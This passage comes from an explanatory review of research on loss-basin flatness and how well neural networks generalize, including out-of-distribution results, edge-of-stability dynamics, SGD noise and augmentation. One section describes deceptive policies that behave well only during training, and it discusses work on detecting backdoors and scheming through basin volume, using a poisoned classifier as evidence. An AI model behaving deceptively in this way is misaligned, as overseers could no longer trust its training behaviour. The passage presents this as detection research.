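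In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested which solutions networks prefer when several cues work equally well. They trained networks on simple objects whose colour, shape, size and other properties always varied together, so any one property was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on objects that combined properties from different classes. For example, if class 1 objects were small and class 3 objects were blue in training, a network's answer for a small blue object would show which cue it used.

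All three types of network tested clearly relied on colour more than on the other cues. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored near 100% on the mixed images when colour defined the correct answer, but about 33%, which is chance level, when another cue did. A ResNet also used some of the other cues. On photographs of faces, the networks tended to use ethnicity more than gender or age.

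To find out why, Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks to use each unpopular cue, with mixed images whose labels followed only that cue. They then examined the loss on the original training set around both kinds of solution. The solutions that used preferred cues were in flatter regions and much more abundant in weight space. They attribute this to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. A rule based on colour needs a shorter program than one based on shape, and far more weight settings implement simple rules than complex ones.

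This is close to the worst case for the idea that breadth protects against unfamiliar inputs. If shape is the intended rule and colour the accidental cue, the solution in the broader basin fails when shape and colour no longer match. Breadth favors the simpler rule, colour, whichever rule is intended, so it helps if colour is the intended one.

Other work suggests that the preference can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied only on the simplest feature in synthetic datasets where every feature predicted the label perfectly. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proves, under its assumptions about the data, that if a single feature separates the classes with a straight boundary, networks with one hidden layer trained with SGD rely almost exclusively on it, however many other features separate the classes with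 curved boundaries. Both results concern idealized data. In photographs, cues rarely predict the label perfectly, and networks may combine several of them, as the ResNet did.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, extra images removed flat solutions because those solutions got the new images wrong. But a network that recognises cows by the grass around them will get new images of cows right if those cows also stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a review, reports that simply adding data rarely removes the opportunity for such shortcuts. The new examples have to include cases where the cue points to the wrong answer.

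### Why alignment researchers were interested

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, face a more serious version of the same problem. Very different policies, the rules by which a system chooses its actions, can produce identical behavior in training. One policy may be helpful because it has learned the intended goal, while another may pursue a different goal and behave well only while doing so serves that goal. In a comment on Hebbar's post, Rohin Shah explained that if training favors flatter basins, understanding flatness might help predict which kind of policy training finds, such as a deceptive or an honest one. He added that he had not found the evidence for such a preference conclusive.

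Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates can eventually help to detect backdoors, scheming and other hidden behavior. Their poisoned image classifier gives this some support. Its estimated volume was smaller than the normal network's, even when they measured it on clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. But they had a normal network to compare it with, and the difference appeared only late in training. The test also depends on the hidden behavior adding to the information needed to specify the network. The networks that identified objects by color had learned a simpler rule than the alternative, and their basins were broader.

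## Do flatter models do better out of distribution?

Flatter models do not reliably make fewer errors on out-of-distribution data. In the largest comparison, the relation between sharpness and out-of-distribution error was usually weak or negative, and in some groups of models the flatter ones clearly did worse. Most results that favor flatter models concern in-distribution data or networks trained in nearly the same way.

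### Two hypotheses and a rank correlation

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two versions of the idea. Under their strong hypothesis, sharpness and test error rise together across many models, which would suggest a possible causal link. Under their weak hypothesis, the flattest models do well, though some sharp models may too.

They measured the relation with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient, which compares models two at a time:

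τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A pair of models agrees if the sharper model also has the higher test error, so a positive τ supports the case for flatness. For example, 72 models form 2,556 pairs, and τ = −0.5 means that the flatter model made more errors in three quarters of them. A small τ is weak evidence, because chance alone often produces a τ of about 0.1 in either direction among 50 models with no relation between sharpness and error.

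Within each group, they compared only models with the same architecture and the same training examples, because changing either changes the loss surface. They mainly measured worst-case adaptive sharpness, with and without normalized logits.

### Large image classifiers

The first group was 56 vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Steiner and colleagues had trained these models from scratch on ImageNet, varying the weight decay, the data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and whether random parts of the network were switched off during training, as in dropout and stochastic depth. The models' error rates on ordinary ImageNet test images ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences that sharpness might predict.

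The second group consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One was the base model, and Wortsman and colleagues had made the other 71 by fine-tuning it on ImageNet with randomly chosen learning rates, numbers of epochs and other settings. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a new task. The table gives τ when each weight could change by at most 0.2%.

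| Test images | From scratch, unnormalized logits | From scratch, normalized logits | CLIP, unnormalized logits | CLIP, normalized logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.42 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −0.27 | 0.09 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.07 | −0.58 | −0.41 |

Among the CLIP models, sharpness was at most weakly related to error on ordinary ImageNet images, but the flatter models tended to do worse on all three shifted test sets. On ImageNet-A, with unnormalized logits, the flatter model made more errors in about 79% of pairs.

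For the models trained from scratch, normalizing the logits nearly eliminated a negative relation. Normalized sharpness separated the models trained with dropout or stochastic depth from the rest, but the two clusters had similar errors. Within each cluster, models with more weight decay did better on the shifted test sets fairly consistently, but sharpness did not reflect this.

By one measure, flatter models did do better. With normalized logits, average-case adaptive sharpness had a τ of 0.29 to 0.46 for the models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images, which is a moderate relation in the direction the theory predicts. But τ was −0.06 to −0.25 for similar transformers that had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and then on ImageNet. These models generalized better than the ones trained from scratch, yet their worst-case sharpness was higher. Someone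 using flatness to choose a model would have had to know in advance which measure to trust.

### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested 50 of the 100 BERT models whose accuracy on HANS varied widely. When each weight could change by up to 0.05%, the correlation with worst-case sharpness did not exceed 0.04 on any test set. On the three parts of HANS, it was slightly negative, between −0.07 and −0.24.

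Results for average-case sharpness ranged more widely, from −0.58 on the HANS pairs whose two sentences share the same words to 0.24 on another part of HANS. The −0.58 means that flatter models did clearly worse on those pairs.

This comparison may be the most informative, even though its correlations are weak. The models differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so differences in learning rate, data augmentation or weight decay could not have hidden a benefit of flatness or created a false one. The models also varied widely in how much they relied on a misleading cue. If flatness by itself protected against such cues, some sign of it should have appeared here.

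### Small networks trained to a near-perfect fit

Earlier positive results came mostly from small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered whether larger models might behave differently because of the transformer architecture, the size of ImageNet, or because large models often stop training well short of a minimum. They therefore trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only the networks with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, the data augmentation, the strength of SAM, and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images.

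Among the transformers, sharper models tended to have lower error, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Sharpness correlated negatively with ordinary test error in all 48 combinations of sharpness definition and perturbation size, and the lowest correlation was −0.68. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the test images, 47 of the 48 correlations were negative and the other was 0.08.

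Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharper ones clearly had higher test error. But when all the ResNets were pooled, the main measure had a τ of 0.30 with normalized logits and −0.36 without. On corrupted images, the groups overlapped more and the trend was even less clear, with τ ranging from −0.62 to 0.24 across the 48 combinations. Oddly, the best results came from ordinary sharpness, which rescaling can change, and adaptive sharpness often did worse.

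### Pooled trends and trends within groups

A made-up example shows how a trend can reverse when groups are pooled. Suppose three networks trained on plain images have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 10%, 11% and 12%. Three more, trained on augmented images, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 5%, 6% and 7%. Within each group the sharper network always does worse, so τ is 1. Pooling the groups adds nine pairs that combine a plain network with an augmented one, and in all nine the sharper network does better. Six pairs now agree and nine disagree, so τ falls to −0.2. With four large groups arranged in the same way, τ would approach −0.5.

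Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because augmentation raises sharpness and lowers error, while something else links the two within each group. Both trends are real, but the trend within a group is the one to use when choosing among networks from a single training recipe, and the pooled trend is the one to use when choosing between recipes. In this example, it would be wrong to pick the recipe with the flatter networks.

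A trend within a group doesn't show that flatness lowers error, because the ResNets in each group still differed in learning rate and SAM strength. Either could affect both sharpness and error without the change in sharpness causing the change in error.

### The learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues favour the learning rate as the explanation for the conflicting results. In both kinds of CIFAR-10 network, higher learning rates went with lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. The fine-tuned CLIP models showed the same pattern. Sharpness may therefore largely reflect the learning rate, in which case it will predict accuracy only as well as the learning rate does.

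A high learning rate often helps a ResNet that starts from random weights, but it can hurt when fine-tuning CLIP, whose starting weights are already useful. CLIP learned its features from a far larger and more varied collection than ImageNet, and those features work well on sketches and paintings. A small learning rate leaves them mostly intact, while a large one changes them more to suit ImageNet photographs, which can reduce accuracy on other kinds of image. Training with a large learning rate also tends to end in a flatter region, so flatter CLIP models would do worse on shifted data even if flatness itself did no harm.

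This also casts some doubt on earlier positive results. The benefit of a high learning rate is closely tied to the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which also depends on the batch size, the momentum and, in networks with normalization layers, the weight decay. Researchers who study sharpness commonly vary these settings. Thousands of networks can then differ mainly in gradient noise, so a high correlation across them is weaker evidence than one would expect from so many.

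The diagnosis is based on correlations. The CLIP models differed in many settings at once, and this comparison did not vary flatness while holding the learning rate fixed. The BERT models come closest to such a test, and they showed no benefit from flatness. The results do not explain why the flatter ones sometimes did worse.

### Why no single measure works for every task

Results are also inconsistent because the useful measure of sharpness depends on the task. In the diagonal linear networks described earlier, average-case and worst-case sharpness reflect different properties of the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. A calculation with a single input shows why they differ.

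Suppose u = 4, v = 0.5 and the correct product is 2, so that the loss is ½(uv − 2)². The curvature is v² = 0.25 with respect to u and u² = 16 with respect to v. These numbers depend on how the product is split between the weights. To correct for this, let perturbations of u be larger by a factor of √(u/v) and perturbations of v be smaller by the same factor. The first curvature is then multiplied by 8 and the second divided by 8, and both become 2, the size of the product. The mixed second derivative is also 2, so the corrected Hessian is

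| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | 2 | 2 |
| **v** | 2 | 2 |

Its eigenvalues are 0 and 4. Half the trace and half the largest eigenvalue are therefore both 2, which is |β|.

With many standardized, uncorrelated inputs, the full Hessian contains one such block for each input. Average-case sharpness depends on the trace, which sums over the blocks, so it is proportional to the L1 norm, the sum of the |βᵢ|. Worst-case sharpness depends on the largest eigenvalue of any block, so it is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|.

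A small L1 norm is a good sign if the correct rule uses only a few of the inputs, because solutions that spread weight over irrelevant inputs usually have a larger L1 norm. A small largest entry is the better sign if the rule uses all the inputs about equally.

The average-case formula holds at any perfect fit, provided each input has a mean square of 1, so it can be used to compare different solutions to the same training problem. The worst-case formula also requires the inputs to be uncorrelated in the training data. In that case only one set of products fits perfectly, so the formula can't be used to compare perfect fits with different products.

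Andriushchenko and colleagues also checked the relation by experiment. They trained 200 of these networks, with different learning rates and starting weights, on a task in which 90% of the 200 inputs were irrelevant. The corrected trace closely matched the L1 norm and followed the test loss better than the ordinary trace did. But the corrected trace and the corrected largest eigenvalue could rank the networks in opposite orders. Even the right measure reached a τ of only about 0.8, in a model simple enough to analyse on paper. Nobody knows which measure is right for a vision transformer on real photographs.

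### Sharper networks that were more accurate

Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained each network several times from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, and changed only the regularization (additions to training meant to improve generalization). They repeated this for ten random seeds, and the table gives the averages for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, so a network that is 90% confident but right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2. In the last two columns, higher values mean a sharper minimum.

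| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Calibration error | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.186 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 0.174 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 67.1 | 0.096 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 0.077 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
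| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 0.014 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The unregularized networks were the flattest and had the worst calibration. They were also less accurate than all the others except those with weight decay alone. The best networks were the sharpest by both measures. Plots of the loss along two directions often made the regularized networks look flatter, with wider valleys, but such plots leave out almost all of the directions in weight space.

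Sharpness did not guarantee better results, however. On CIFAR-100, weight decay alone made the networks sharper, but their accuracy on corrupted images fell from 38.8% to 37.9%. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised ordinary test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while the Fisher-Rao norm fell. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the strongest SAM setting tested had the highest Fisher-Rao norm of any setting but were less accurate than unregularized networks.

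A difference in confidence could account for part of the increase in sharpness. Judging by the accuracy figures, the unregularized networks classified essentially every training image correctly, compared with about 97.7% for those trained with augmentation and SAM. A network that fits every training image can become flatter by scaling up its logits, and none of the three measures in this study corrects for that. The unregularized networks may therefore look flat because they are overconfident, which would fit their poor calibration. In the large-scale comparison, normalizing the logits removed most of the negative relation among the ImageNet models trained from scratch, so the effect can be large.

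### Sharpness as a property of the function

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose a broader, "function-centric" explanation, in which the sharpness of a minimum reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned, such as how tightly its decision boundaries fit the data. A complex function can be good or bad, so sharpness alone doesn't indicate quality.

To test this, they trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one. When they gave some of the points random labels, the networks drew irregular boundaries around individual points, ended in much sharper minima and generally did worse on test data. This agrees with the earlier finding that networks poisoned with wrong answers have small basins.

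In a second version, they kept all the labels correct and moved the circles closer together. Every network still classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A boundary in a narrow gap has less room to move, so the weights must be more precise. High sharpness can therefore be a sign of a demanding task as well as of memorized errors.

This result offers only limited reassurance about unfamiliar inputs, because the test points came from the same circles as the training points. If noise moved all the points slightly, more of them would cross a boundary in a narrow gap than one in a wide gap. The sharper networks would then make more errors because of the layout of the data, not because of a poor choice of minimum.

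In a further experiment, two measures of sharpness gave opposite results, which is a problem for treating sharpness as complexity. ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing shares of random labels, and their sharpness was then measured on the original, correctly labelled images. With entirely random labels, the Fisher-Rao norm was 283 and relative flatness was 47, compared with 5.57 and 4,971 for the accurate networks trained with augmentation and SAM. The memorizing network was therefore about 50 times sharper than the accurate one by the first measure and about 100 times flatter by the second. If both measures reflect complexity, they reflect very different kinds. The comparison is also uneven, because a network trained on random labels isn't at a minimum of the loss on the correct labels.

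The paper does not formally define function complexity, and it acknowledges that the causal relation between training method, learned function and sharpness is unresolved. Its matched design is a firmer contribution. In a separate set of 240 networks, flatter minima were associated with smaller gaps between training and test accuracy among the unregularized networks, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. The paper warns that pooling networks with different architectures or training settings can reverse such trends.

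### Positive results on familiar data

Many studies find that flatter networks generalize better in-distribution. In one of the largest, Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 predictors across over 10,000 trained networks, and some measures of sharpness were among the more successful. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two predictors from Jiang and colleagues that combined sharpness with weight size reached rank correlations of only 0.360 and 0.398.

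They suspected that combining sharpness and complexity in one formula had lost information, so they compared only pairs of networks in which one had lower values of both, and counted how often that network still generalized worse. With suitable measures, sharpness and complexity together explained much of the in-distribution gap in most of their settings. Measuring sharpness with large weight perturbations often worked much better than using the tiny ones that define curvature, and the size of the perturbation usually mattered more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue.

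Cheng and colleagues also distinguish whether a quantity explains a model's performance from whether penalizing it improves performance. Weight decay often improves a network, but the size of the weights is not always a reliable guide to which network is best, because rescaling can change their size without changing the function. Similarly, penalizing sharpness could improve accuracy even if sharpness is a poor predictor across models, so the weak correlations above don't prove that such methods fail.

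New measures of sharpness regularly outperform old ones on in-distribution data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) reports a stronger correlation for its own measure than for worst-case or adaptive sharpness across 1,152 CIFAR networks. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) finds a consistent relation within each of several convolutional architectures. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also claims the strongest correlation among the measures it compares. But its measure has an adjustable parameter, and the reported figures use the value that correlated best, which gives it an advantage over measures with nothing to adjust.

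Outside image classification, sharper models can generalize better even in-distribution. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), GPT-2 language models trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles with the AdamW optimizer tended to have smaller gaps between training and test loss when they were sharper. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) finds that sharpness follows calibration closely on training data but less consistently on test data.

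### Adversarial robustness

The strongest positive correlation between flatness and out-of-distribution performance comes from adversarial training, which trains networks to resist attack. Each step searches for tiny pixel changes that raise the loss, then trains the network on the altered images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied many variants of this method on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when random noise changes the weights, scaling the noise to the size of each layer and repeating the attack after each change.

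Networks that were flatter by this measure had a lower loss on attacked test images, with a linear correlation (not Kendall's τ) of 0.85. Worst-case sharpness gave a weaker correlation of 0.54. Within a single training run, the network's minimum also became sharper as it began to overfit and its loss on attacked test images rose.

Sharpness was less closely related to the actual error rate. Among the methods listed in detail, the one that produced the flattest network had a sharpness of 0.28 and misclassified 58.6% of attacked test images. A network trained with stronger data augmentation had a sharpness of 0.49 but misclassified 54.0%. Many of the networks had such a high loss on attacked images that lowering it mainly reduced their confidence in wrong answers and corrected few of them.

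This is good evidence for flatness, but the study mostly measures how well robustness carries over from training images to test images, because the networks trained on the same type of attack used in the test. That is closer to ordinary generalization, with attacked images in place of clean ones, than to a change of domain. Stutz and colleagues also say that flatness of the ordinary loss, which most work on out-of-distribution accuracy uses, cannot be expected to correlate with adversarial robustness.

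### Fake speech from unfamiliar sources

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that flatter models tended to do better under a real change of domain in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection*. They trained systems to distinguish real from synthetic speech using about 25,000 clean English recordings, then tested them on recordings with other languages, other synthesis methods and lower sound quality. Across 24 systems, lower sharpness was associated with fewer errors on all six out-of-domain test sets in the correlation analysis. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 and was highest on recordings from uncontrolled, real-world sources.

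However, Huang and colleagues measured sharpness on the test recordings themselves, which could produce much of the correlation. Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the slope of the loss, which is steeper for wrong answers. The slope of the loss with respect to a system's output is about 0.01 when the system gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and about 0.99 when that probability is 0.01. A system that makes many confident mistakes on a test set will tend to look sharp on that test set, whatever the shape of its training basin.

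The 24 systems also had different architectures. Some were trained from scratch, and others started from models pretrained on large amounts of speech. With ordinary training, the system without pretraining had an error rate of about 34% on the real-world recordings, compared with 6% to 7% for systems built on a large multilingual model. In the paper's direct comparison, a pretrained system also had lower sharpness than the one trained from scratch. Pretraining could lower both sharpness and error, and so create a correlation across the pooled systems even if flatness had no effect on error. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare systems with the same architecture and pretraining, and measure their sharpness on the training recordings.

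## How do ordinary training settings change the breadth of the basin?

The learning rate has the clearest effect on breadth, because gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size. Small batches usually lead to even flatter minima, although some patterns of label noise push training towards sharper ones. Whether data augmentation and weight decay broaden the basin depends on how researchers measure flatness. Some of these settings also improve out-of-distribution accuracy, but the experiments change other things along with breadth, so they do not show that breadth caused the improvement.

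### The limit that the learning rate sets

On the one-weight loss L = ½λw², the gradient is λw. Each step of gradient descent therefore replaces w with

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

where η is the learning rate (α in the first section). The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At λ = 19, w changes sign at every step and shrinks by 10%. At λ = 21, it changes sign and grows by 10%, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

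With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue has to stay below 2/η. A larger learning rate lowers this limit and rules out more sharp minima.

Ruling out sharp minima need not change what the network computes, however. Take the two-weight network without its ReLU, f(x) = abx, trained on the single point x = 1 with correct output 1. At a perfect fit, ab = 1 and the largest eigenvalue is a² + b². With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at a positive a only between about 0.22 and 4.47. With η = 0.5, the range narrows to between about 0.52 and 1.93. The larger learning rate rules out more of the sharp solutions, but every solution in either range computes f(x) = x.

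### The edge of stability

When gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step (full-batch training), the largest eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, the limit, according to work reviewed by Huang and Deng (2026) in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability in 2021 and, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), documented it across architectures, datasets and loss functions. That paper's own example is a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, for which the limit is 4.

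On a perfect quadratic, crossing the limit would make training diverge. In a real network the loss spikes, the largest eigenvalue falls back, and training continues. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Each step multiplies the difference a² − b² by

1 − η²(ab − 1)²

and at a perfect fit the largest eigenvalue equals √((a² − b²)² + 4). If the valley is too steep, the weights bounce from side to side and the error ab − 1 stays away from zero. As long as the bounces are not huge, each one shrinks the difference between a² and b², which moves the weights along the valley towards its flattest point, (1, 1). The bouncing dies down once the valley is flat enough. With very small steps the difference hardly changes, and training ends at whatever sharpness its starting point leads to.

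Larger networks have an opposing tendency to become sharper as they learn, so the largest eigenvalue hovers near the limit instead of staying below it. Cohen and colleagues described the average path in 2025 with a model called the central flow, which *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) summarizes. Suppose the weights oscillate along the steepest direction with a mean square distance of σ². Their average loss is then higher than the loss at the centre of the oscillation by ½σ² times the largest eigenvalue. Training behaves as if it were lowering this average loss, so the centre moves in the direction

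−(gradient of L) − ½σ² × (gradient of the largest eigenvalue)

The second term pushes training towards flatter regions. The oscillation is just large enough to keep the largest eigenvalue from exceeding 2/η, so the central flow is ordinary descent confined to the region where that eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic, as *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out. That paper recovers the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent for losses that consist of a steep valley with a much gentler slope along its floor. The central flow follows the average path, so it leaves out individual spikes in the loss. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous model that reproduces both these spikes and the oscillations in curvature.

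In full-batch training, the learning rate largely determines the final value of the largest eigenvalue, which is about 20 for η = 0.1 and about 200 for η = 0.01 if training lasts long enough to reach the edge of stability. Sharpness could therefore act as a stand-in for the learning rate when researchers compare many models, as Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected. The theory describes only the training loss, so it gives no reason to expect better predictions on a new domain.

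### Gradient noise and batch size

Small batches add a further constraint, because a step has to be stable for the examples in the batch and not only on average. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) describes this idea of dynamical stability. A network that fits its training data perfectly has no gradient on any example, so SGD could in principle stay at any such minimum. But if the minimum is unstable, a tiny disturbance can drive the weights away.

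Suppose the loss has its minimum at w = 0 for every example, with curvature 0 for half the examples and 30 for the other half. The average curvature is 15, so full-batch training with η = 0.1 halves the distance to the minimum at each step. With one example per step, w either stays where it is or gets multiplied by −2. In general, the mean square of the multiplier is

(1 − η × average curvature)² + η² × (variance of the curvature) / B

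where B is the batch size. Here this is 0.25 + 2.25/B, which is below 1 only if B is at least 4. Training with smaller batches would leave this minimum, though full-batch training would be comfortable in it.

Researchers often treat SGD as full-batch gradient descent plus random noise whose variance is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Huang and Deng explain that this ratio acts like a temperature. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the temperature unchanged, while momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The approximation fails at large batch sizes, where the effects of finite steps matter more than noise. Huang and Deng also report that noise from small batches typically keeps the curvature below 2/η, so SGD tends to end in flatter minima than full-batch descent at the same learning rate.

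The direction of the noise matters as well as its amount. With squared error, an example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output, and the same output gradients make up most of the Hessian near a good fit. The noise is therefore usually strongest in the steepest directions. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) tested the effect of direction by running full-batch gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until the network classified every training example correctly, and then continuing from that sharp minimum with different kinds of noise. SGD and gradient descent with artificial noise aligned with the Hessian both escaped the minimum, but gradient descent with noise of equal strength in all directions did not.

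This is good evidence that gradient noise can affect breadth. The evidence that greater breadth improves accuracy comes mainly from ordinary test sets, as in Keskar and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes, so it does not show whether the extra breadth helps on a new domain.

### Label noise and a reversed preference

Random errors in the labels can also steer training towards flat minima if they change at every step. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that SGD with such noise converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The learning rate, batch size and amount of label noise set the strength of the penalty. Large learning rates also make the penalty stronger for large eigenvalues than for small ones. In the earlier experiments, where the wrong labels were fixed, networks that memorized them ended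 in narrower basins.

The penalty arises because SGD with a finite learning rate approximately minimizes

training loss + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradient)

When the two-weight network fits perfectly, an error of e in the label produces the gradient −e(b, a). Its squared length, e²(a² + b²), is e² times the largest eigenvalue, so reducing the gradient's fluctuations also reduces sharpness.

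*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly which solutions SGD tends toward in deep linear networks. When the network has more than one output, SGD tends toward the flattest solution only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. Otherwise, it can tend toward a much sharper one.

A small case, which follows from their formulas, has one input x that is equally often 1 and −1, a first-layer weight a, and two output weights b₁ and b₂. The first output should equal x and the second should be zero, so a perfect fit has b₁ = 1/a and b₂ = 0. If the label noise has variance s₁ on the first output and s₂ on the second, then

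trace of the Hessian = 2a² + 1/a²

gradient fluctuation = (s₁ + s₂)a² + s₁/a²

When s₁ = s₂, the fluctuation is a constant times the trace, and both are lowest at a² ≈ 0.71, where the trace is 2.83. When s₁ = 0.01 and s₂ = 1, the fluctuation is lowest at a² ≈ 0.10, where the trace is about 10.2. Noise on the second output disturbs b₂ by an amount proportional to a, so SGD shrinks a, and b₁ must grow to compensate. As s₁ approaches zero, the solution SGD favors becomes arbitrarily sharp.

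Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including recurrent networks and transformers. The more unevenly they spread the noise over the outputs, the sharper the trained networks became, for both regression and classification. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent stopped the drift towards sharper solutions, which links the effect to gradient noise.

These results show that noise affects the breadth of the basin, because the experimenters changed the noise and the sharpness changed as a result. In the small case, however, all the solutions compute the same function, so the sharper and flatter ones are equally accurate.

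### Data augmentation

Augmentation changes the function a network learns, so it can plausibly affect both basin breadth and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) argue that augmentation improves accuracy by flattening the minimum, provided the altered images densely cover the neighbourhood of each original.

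The argument starts from the equivalence between changing weights and changing inputs. An image classifier has many more inputs than outputs, so for any small change to the weights, each image generally has some small change that would alter the outputs in the same way. If the network has zero loss on every altered image within a distance γ of an original, it keeps zero loss under any weight change whose matching image changes are all smaller than γ. Each image can have its own matching change, so this avoids the earlier difficulty of finding one weight change to match different noise on every input.

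The argument treats the network as linear for small changes. The radius it guarantees in weight space is

γ × (smallest response to an input change) / (largest response to a weight change)

where the responses are singular values of the matrices of derivatives. Yoo and Yoon measured 0.20 and 52.56 on CIFAR-100, so γ = 0.1 guarantees a radius of only about 0.0004. By comparison, one of their flatness measures adds noise with standard deviation 0.05 to every weight, which would move a network with a million weights a total distance of about 50. Even if the theorem holds, it says little about flatness at that scale.

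Their theorem on flatness also compares the narrowest solutions that fit each dataset perfectly, rather than the solutions that training finds. For the last step, from flatness to new distributions, they adapt the bound from Cha and colleagues, so their result has the same very large confidence term, which grows as the radius shrinks.

Of the five augmentations tested, AugMix and PixMix mix several images into one, RandAugment applies combinations of standard alterations, and DeepAugment and StyleAug use image-to-image networks to change an image's style. In the table, "close copies" is the share of altered CIFAR-100 images within a distance of 0.1 of their originals. "Nearby loss" is the average loss on CIFAR-100 after adding the noise to the weights, so lower values count as flatter. CIFAR-100-C contains corrupted test images.

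| Augmentation | Close copies (%) | Nearby loss | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | PACS accuracy (%) | OfficeHome accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | – | 2.37 | 59.1 | 79.8 | 68.2 |
| AugMix | 2.0 | 1.87 | 42.6 | 82.1 | 68.5 |
| RandAugment | 0.6 | 1.67 | 46.6 | 83.4 | 67.4 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 1.40 | 35.1 | 79.5 | 63.7 |
| DeepAugment | 0.0 | 2.38 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 44.7 |
| StyleAug | 0.0 | 3.39 | 70.9 | 83.7 | 64.5 |

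On CIFAR-100, the three augmentations that produce close copies led to flatter networks and fewer errors on corrupted images. The other two, DeepAugment and StyleAug, did neither. Some of the difference in flatness may reflect how well the networks fit the data, because nearby loss is the average loss, not the rise in loss. The DeepAugment and StyleAug networks scored only 49.3% and 38.8% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, compared with 64.8% without augmentation, so their nearby loss could be high for that reason alone. The DeepAugment network was the flattest of the six when flatness was measured by the largest noise that leaves the loss nearly unchanged.

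The broader conclusion also depends on the measure used. In the matched comparison by Mason-Williams and colleagues, augmentation made networks sharper on two measures that correct for rescaling.

Results on new domains fit the theory less well. StyleAug gave the highest accuracy on PACS, although it produced no close copies and its CIFAR networks were the sharpest by nearby loss. Only AugMix improved accuracy on both PACS and OfficeHome, and its gain on OfficeHome was just 0.3 points. Yoo and Yoon measured flatness only on CIFAR and the ImageNet datasets, so the table cannot show whether the networks that did best on new domains were flat.

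Two more results suggest that the variety of the altered images matters more than how densely they surround the originals. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment each placed about 1.1% of altered images within a distance of 40 of the original. AugMix left the error on corrupted images almost unchanged at 69.3%, while DeepAugment cut it from 69.4% to 56.7%. Each method had only one training run. On CIFAR-100, combining DeepAugment with StyleAug still placed no altered images near the originals, yet error on corrupted images fell to 53.5%, lower than with either method alone or with no augmentation.

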